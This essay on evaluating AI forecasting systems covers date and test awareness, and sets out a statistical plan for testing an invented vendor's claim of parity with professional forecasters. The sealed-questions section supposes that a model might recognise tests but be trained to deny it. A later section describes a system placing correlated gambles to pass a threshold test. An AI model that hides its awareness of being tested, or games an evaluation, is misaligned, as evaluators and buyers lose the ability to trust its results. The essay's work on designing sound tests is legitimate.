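A model's statements about itself are weak evidence of what it knows, as Paleka and colleagues showed when they tested GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. To test whether a model can work out the date, a tester therefore has to keep the date and any hints about it out of the prompt. The model can then give a probability for each month, and the tester can score these probabilities against the actual month. A simple baseline would always name the month of the model's release.

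Sealed questions, which testers write for the occasion and keep secret until the test, solve part of the problem by preventing a model from recognising a published test or repeating answers from its training data. To measure whether a model can tell tests from real use, testers could show it 200 unpublished conversations, 50 from tests and 150 from real use, and ask for the probability that each is a test. A model that always gave 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875, so only a lower score would show that it can distinguish the two.

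The forecaster's dilemma applies here too. Transcripts in which a model remarks that it is probably in a test do not show that it can recognize tests, because a model that made the same remark to every user would produce just as many. Testers also have to count how often the model makes the remark in ordinary conversations.

Sealing the questions can't guarantee an honest answer. A proper score rewards honesty only if the model is trying to score well, and a model might have been trained to deny that it recognises tests. New questions can also look artificial. Live forecasting questions are less prone to this, because a question about next month's flu admissions can be the same whether an evaluator or a hospital asks it. A question about 2023 that tells the model to pretend the year isn't over reveals the test to any model that has learned how 2023 ended.

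## Designing a test of one vendor's claim

Suppose a company called Larkfield says that its AI system "forecasts world events as well as professional forecasters", and a government department is deciding whether to buy it. Both are invented, but the figures used to plan the test come from real tournaments.

### Turning the claim into a hypothesis

Larkfield's claim leaves unclear which events and professionals it covers and how close "as well as" has to be. A testable version would be: "On yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and health that resolve within three months, version 3.2 of the system, working without human help, has an average score per question less than 5 points below that of a team of ten professional forecasters."

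The points are FutureEval's head-to-head scores. If the professionals gave the outcome 70%, a shortfall of 5 points means the system gave it about 67%. These 5 points are the margin, the largest loss of accuracy the department would accept for a cheaper or faster service. The department should set the margin itself, because a company could pick one so wide that almost any system would pass. With a margin of 30 points, even the bots that lost to the professionals by 20 points in Q2 2025 would have passed.

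The professionals should be free to use AI, because any experts the department hired instead of Larkfield would use it too. Metaculus allows this in its human contests, as long as the final forecasts reflect the person's own decisions.

The test also needs a simple AI baseline, which could be a plain bot like those in FutureEval, built on the same language model as Larkfield's system. Metaculus gives its plain bots a prompt of about 30 lines, with instructions to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before giving a probability. The plain bot should receive the same news articles as Larkfield's system, so that any difference between their results comes from what the system does with the news. This comparison would hide any advantage Larkfield's system has in finding news, so a second plain bot should run its own ordinary search.

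### How many questions

The number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ points is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / δ².

SD is the standard deviation of the score difference across questions. The 1.96 limits the test to a 5% chance of finding a gap when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ points, which is its power. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a more general version of the formula for tests of language models.

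The SD comes from the published 95% interval for the spring 2026 comparison, −4.87 to 2.37, which extends 3.62 points either side of the average. Dividing 3.62 by 1.98 gives a standard error of 1.82, and multiplying that by the square root of the number of questions, 99, gives an SD of about 18. The summer figure below is rougher because it comes from Wilson's p-value and assumes about 100 shared questions.

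| Season | SD per question | Questions to detect a 5-point gap | Questions to detect a 1.25-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 18 | about 100 | about 1,650 |
| Summer 2026 | 32 | about 320 | about 5,100 |
| Q2 2025 | 42 | about 550 | about 8,800 |

In spring 2026 the Pros answered about 100 questions in 14 weeks. At that pace, 550 questions would take a year and a half and 1,650 would take four and a half years. No practical test with professionals could therefore show whether Larkfield's system is 1.25 points behind them.

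The SD depends partly on how much the two sides disagree. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows this for the Brier score. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, the standard error of the difference between their average scores over 100 questions is at most 0.01, however the events turn out. This may be why the SD was lower in 2026, when the bots' forecasts had become more like the Pros'. A system that makes unusual forecasts needs a longer test. The department could run a pilot of 50 questions, have someone calculate the SD without revealing which side was ahead, and use it to set the number of questions for the real test.

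Both sides should answer the same questions, because a hard question then lowers both scores and mostly cancels out. If the two sides' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal spread, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

Researchers can't always choose the number of questions. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), a study of whether deliberation improves language models' forecasts, was limited to the 202 questions of a Metaculus tournament. In its noisiest comparison, a change had to be at least 6.1 points on the scale used here for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The observed change was 0.8 points, so deliberation may have had no effect or a moderate one.

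### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A company can get a result of "no significant difference" by asking too few questions. With ten questions and an SD of 18, the 95% interval extends 13 points on either side of the average, so a system that trailed by an average of 12 points would not be significantly worse.

In FutureEval, for example, the bots trailed by 8.9 points in Q4 2024, but the difference was not statistically significant. A company could have announced then that AI had drawn level, but the bots lost by 17.7 and 20.0 points in the next two quarters. Metaculus warns that the spring 2026 result "should not be confused with a tie". Astral Codex Ten was less careful and concluded from the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup that people and AI systems were in "a statistical dead heat". De Neufville explains that "parity" on ForecastBench means statistically indistinguishable,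 which is weaker than showing that the gap is small.

To show that a gap is small, evaluators need an equivalence test. It starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and the system passes only if the data make that implausible. To pass, the 90% interval for the average difference must lie entirely within the margin on both sides. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each allowing a 5% chance of error.

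For spring 2026, the 90% interval is −1.25 ± 1.66 × 1.82, or −4.28 to 1.78.

| Season | Average | 90% interval | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.28 to 1.78 | Pass | Fail |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −5.5 to 5.0 | Fail | Fail |

The summer result fails at both margins because its interval is wider, even though its average is closer to zero. The spring pass is only an illustration, since nobody had announced a margin before the season. A company that saw these figures before setting a margin would naturally choose 5 over 4.

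Larkfield says only that its system is as good as the professionals, so the department can ignore the upper limit. The test plan would contain this rule:

| 90% interval for Larkfield's average against the professionals | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above −5 | Supported |
| Entirely below −5 | Rejected |
| Includes −5 | Undecided |

If Larkfield's system is as good as the professionals, the test needs about 80 questions to give it an 80% chance of passing at the spring SD, and about 430 at the Q2 2025 SD. The plan must fix the number of questions in advance, because a company that could stop whenever the interval looked good would have many chances to pass. Larkfield can claim that its software adds accuracy only if the 95% interval for its lead over the plain bot is entirely above zero. Otherwise, the department might get the same forecasts from the underlying model for much less money.

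### Outcomes that depend on one another

The calculations so far treat every question as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions depend on who wins one election, which is a coin flip. The professionals give each of these questions 50%. Larkfield's system gives 90% to the answers that would follow if one party won. That party wins, and the system gains 59 points on each of the 20 questions. On the other 80, it trails by an average of 8 points. Its overall average is +5.4, so one lucky guess makes it appear to beat the professionals.

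If the evaluators treat the 100 questions as independent, the 90% interval runs from roughly 0 to 10 and the system passes. They should resample by cluster instead, where a cluster is a group of questions that share a cause:

1. Before any outcome is known, someone independent assigns each question to a cluster. Here there are 81 clusters, the election and 80 single questions.
2. A program draws 81 clusters at random, with repeats allowed, and takes all the questions in each.
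3. It calculates the average score difference for that draw.
4. It repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the averages is the interval.

About 37% of the draws leave out the election, and those average around −8. The interval therefore includes −5, and the verdict changes from "supported" to "undecided".

Resampling can't account for the other election result, because the election happened only once and no draw includes that result. If the system had matched the professionals on the other 80 questions, its gamble would have let it pass even with cluster resampling. Such gambles worsen a proper score on average, but they can improve the chance of passing a pass-or-fail test. MacKay points out that a forecaster's bonus should be proportional to a proper score and not depend on passing a threshold. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted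 to arranging his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They recommend testing in several periods, with forecast dates far enough apart that a given election is uncertain in only one of them. The department could also allow no more than five questions on any one event, which would reduce this gamble's effect on the overall average from a gain of 12 points to a gain of 3.

A tester can estimate in advance how many more questions dependence requires. If each event has m questions, and score differences within an event have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many questions as it would if they were independent. With three questions per event and a correlation of 0.25, the 430 questions become about 650. The formula uses the correlation between score differences rather than outcomes, because a surprise that worsens Larkfield's and the professionals' scores equally doesn't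 change the difference between them.

Treating related questions as independent can have a trivial or severe effect on the standard error. Miller recalculated standard errors for reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independent questions, so the questions provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On another test, it was 10% larger. Metaculus gives lower weights to some related questions in its bot tournament, but in spring 2026 the same ten bots ranked highest with or without the weights.

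Disease forecasts are harder to divide into clusters. Flu spreads between neighbouring states and one week's error often continues into the next, so neither single states nor single weeks are independent clusters. Evaluators can instead resample blocks of several consecutive weeks, with every state included in each block. In the 2025–26 FluSight season, each model could submit up to 212 forecasts at each of 27 weekly deadlines, or 5,724 in total. But the season contained only about seven four-week blocks, too few for a precise confidence interval.

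### The best of many entries

Luck affects comparisons between two forecasters more than most people expect. MacKay considers 100 events that each have a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60% every time has a 16% chance of getting a better Brier score than one who correctly says 50%. Over 400 events, the chance is still 2%. MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting contest for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002. A margin of about 0.02 would have been good evidence of skill, so he concludes that he was probably lucky.

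The problem gets worse if Larkfield can enter many versions of its system and report only the best one. The table assumes 99 questions, the spring 2026 standard deviation, and independent errors.

| Versions entered | Best version's average if all are exactly as good as the professionals | Chance that at least one passes if all are really 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | +2.1 | 23% |
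| 20 | +3.4 | 64% |
| 100 | +4.6 | 99% |

Versions of one company's system would share many errors, which would make the effect smaller but not reverse it. In spring 2026, the ten highest-ranked bots in FutureEval had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide. Metaculus could not clearly separate any of them from the others, so the top bot's rank was partly due to luck.

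Larkfield can still try out twenty versions, but it should do so on a first set of questions, then name one version and test it on new questions. FutureEval chooses its bot team in much the same way.

### Who controls the system

The plan should identify the system exactly, including the underlying model, prompts, code, search tools and settings. Larkfield should then keep the system unchanged during the test. If the developer withdraws the model halfway through, switching to another model creates a new system, which needs a new record.

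Tournaments are usually less strict because their organizers also want bots to improve. In summer 2026, Metaculus encouraged builders to enter an early version and improve it during the season, so a bot's final score may cover several versions. Metaculus's 2024 rules prohibited builders from changing a bot after looking at its forecasts on open questions, since this would amount to human help, but allowed them to test changes on closed questions.

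Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* requires every bot to post its reasoning with each forecast and builders to let Metaculus inspect their code. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* lets teams keep their code private. Both sets of rules are reasonable for a public contest, but the department needs stricter ones.

| | FutureEval | ForecastBench | Test of Larkfield |
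|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | One prize-eligible bot per user | Developers can enter several | One, named in advance |
| Time to answer | 90 minutes | 24 hours | 90 minutes |
| Code | Open to inspection by Metaculus | Can stay private | Frozen copy run by an outsider |
| Other people's forecasts | Allowed if public, under the 2024 rules | Market price supplied | Allowed, but logged |

A company can enter more than one bot under a rule of "one prize-eligible bot per user". Preseen had two in the spring 2026 top ten, in second and fifth place. The AI Weather Quest allows more entries. According to ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, a team can use three models and submit forecasts of five variables at two horizons from each, for a total of 30 submissions a week. A team that did well on only one of them could still advertise that result.

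If Larkfield refuses to hand over its code, it could run the system on its own computers while an outsider sends the questions at unannounced times. This makes human editing harder but can't rule it out. The system should save every prompt, article and answer with a timestamp, so that the outsider can check whether the system read a market price and can give the plain bot the same articles. Larkfield should also log every human action. Restarting a crashed server is harmless, but if someone changes a forecast that looks odd, the claim that the system works alone is false.

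The test also needs a rule for missing forecasts, such as counting each one as 50%. Metaculus' software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst forecasts. Metaculus notes that people can't submit such forecasts either.

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the outsider could run the system several times on each one. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The gain would probably be smaller in forecasting, where much of the noise comes from the events themselves. The evaluators should average the scores of the runs rather than the forecasts, because averaging the forecasts creates a different and probably better system. Testing that system is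 fair only if Larkfield sells averaged forecasts.

Finally, the department should register the plan publicly before the first question and have the right to publish the result, whatever it is. If twenty companies with systems 5 points worse than the professionals each ran a private test, on average one would pass, and the public would probably hear only about that one.

### What a short test cannot reach

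A system could pass this test and still be dangerously wrong about rare events. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any three-month period. The professionals forecast 2% and Larkfield's system forecasts 1%, half the true risk. On average, this error worsens the system's score by only 0.4 points per question, far less than the 5-point margin. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 5,000 questions.

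The Brier score has a similar weakness. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the other questions scores about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10, which is better. If the department mainly wants warnings of disasters, it should test those warnings separately, across many places and periods, and count every false alarm. The evidence may still be thin.

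A test of five-year forecasts takes at least five years, and by then Larkfield will be selling another system. The department can include questions with deadlines of one week, one month and three months to see whether the system falls further behind as the horizon grows. It can also have both sides record longer-range forecasts now, then score them as the questions resolve. Until then, a pass supports Larkfield's claim only for forecasts of world events up to three months ahead, and Larkfield should state that limit in its advertisement.
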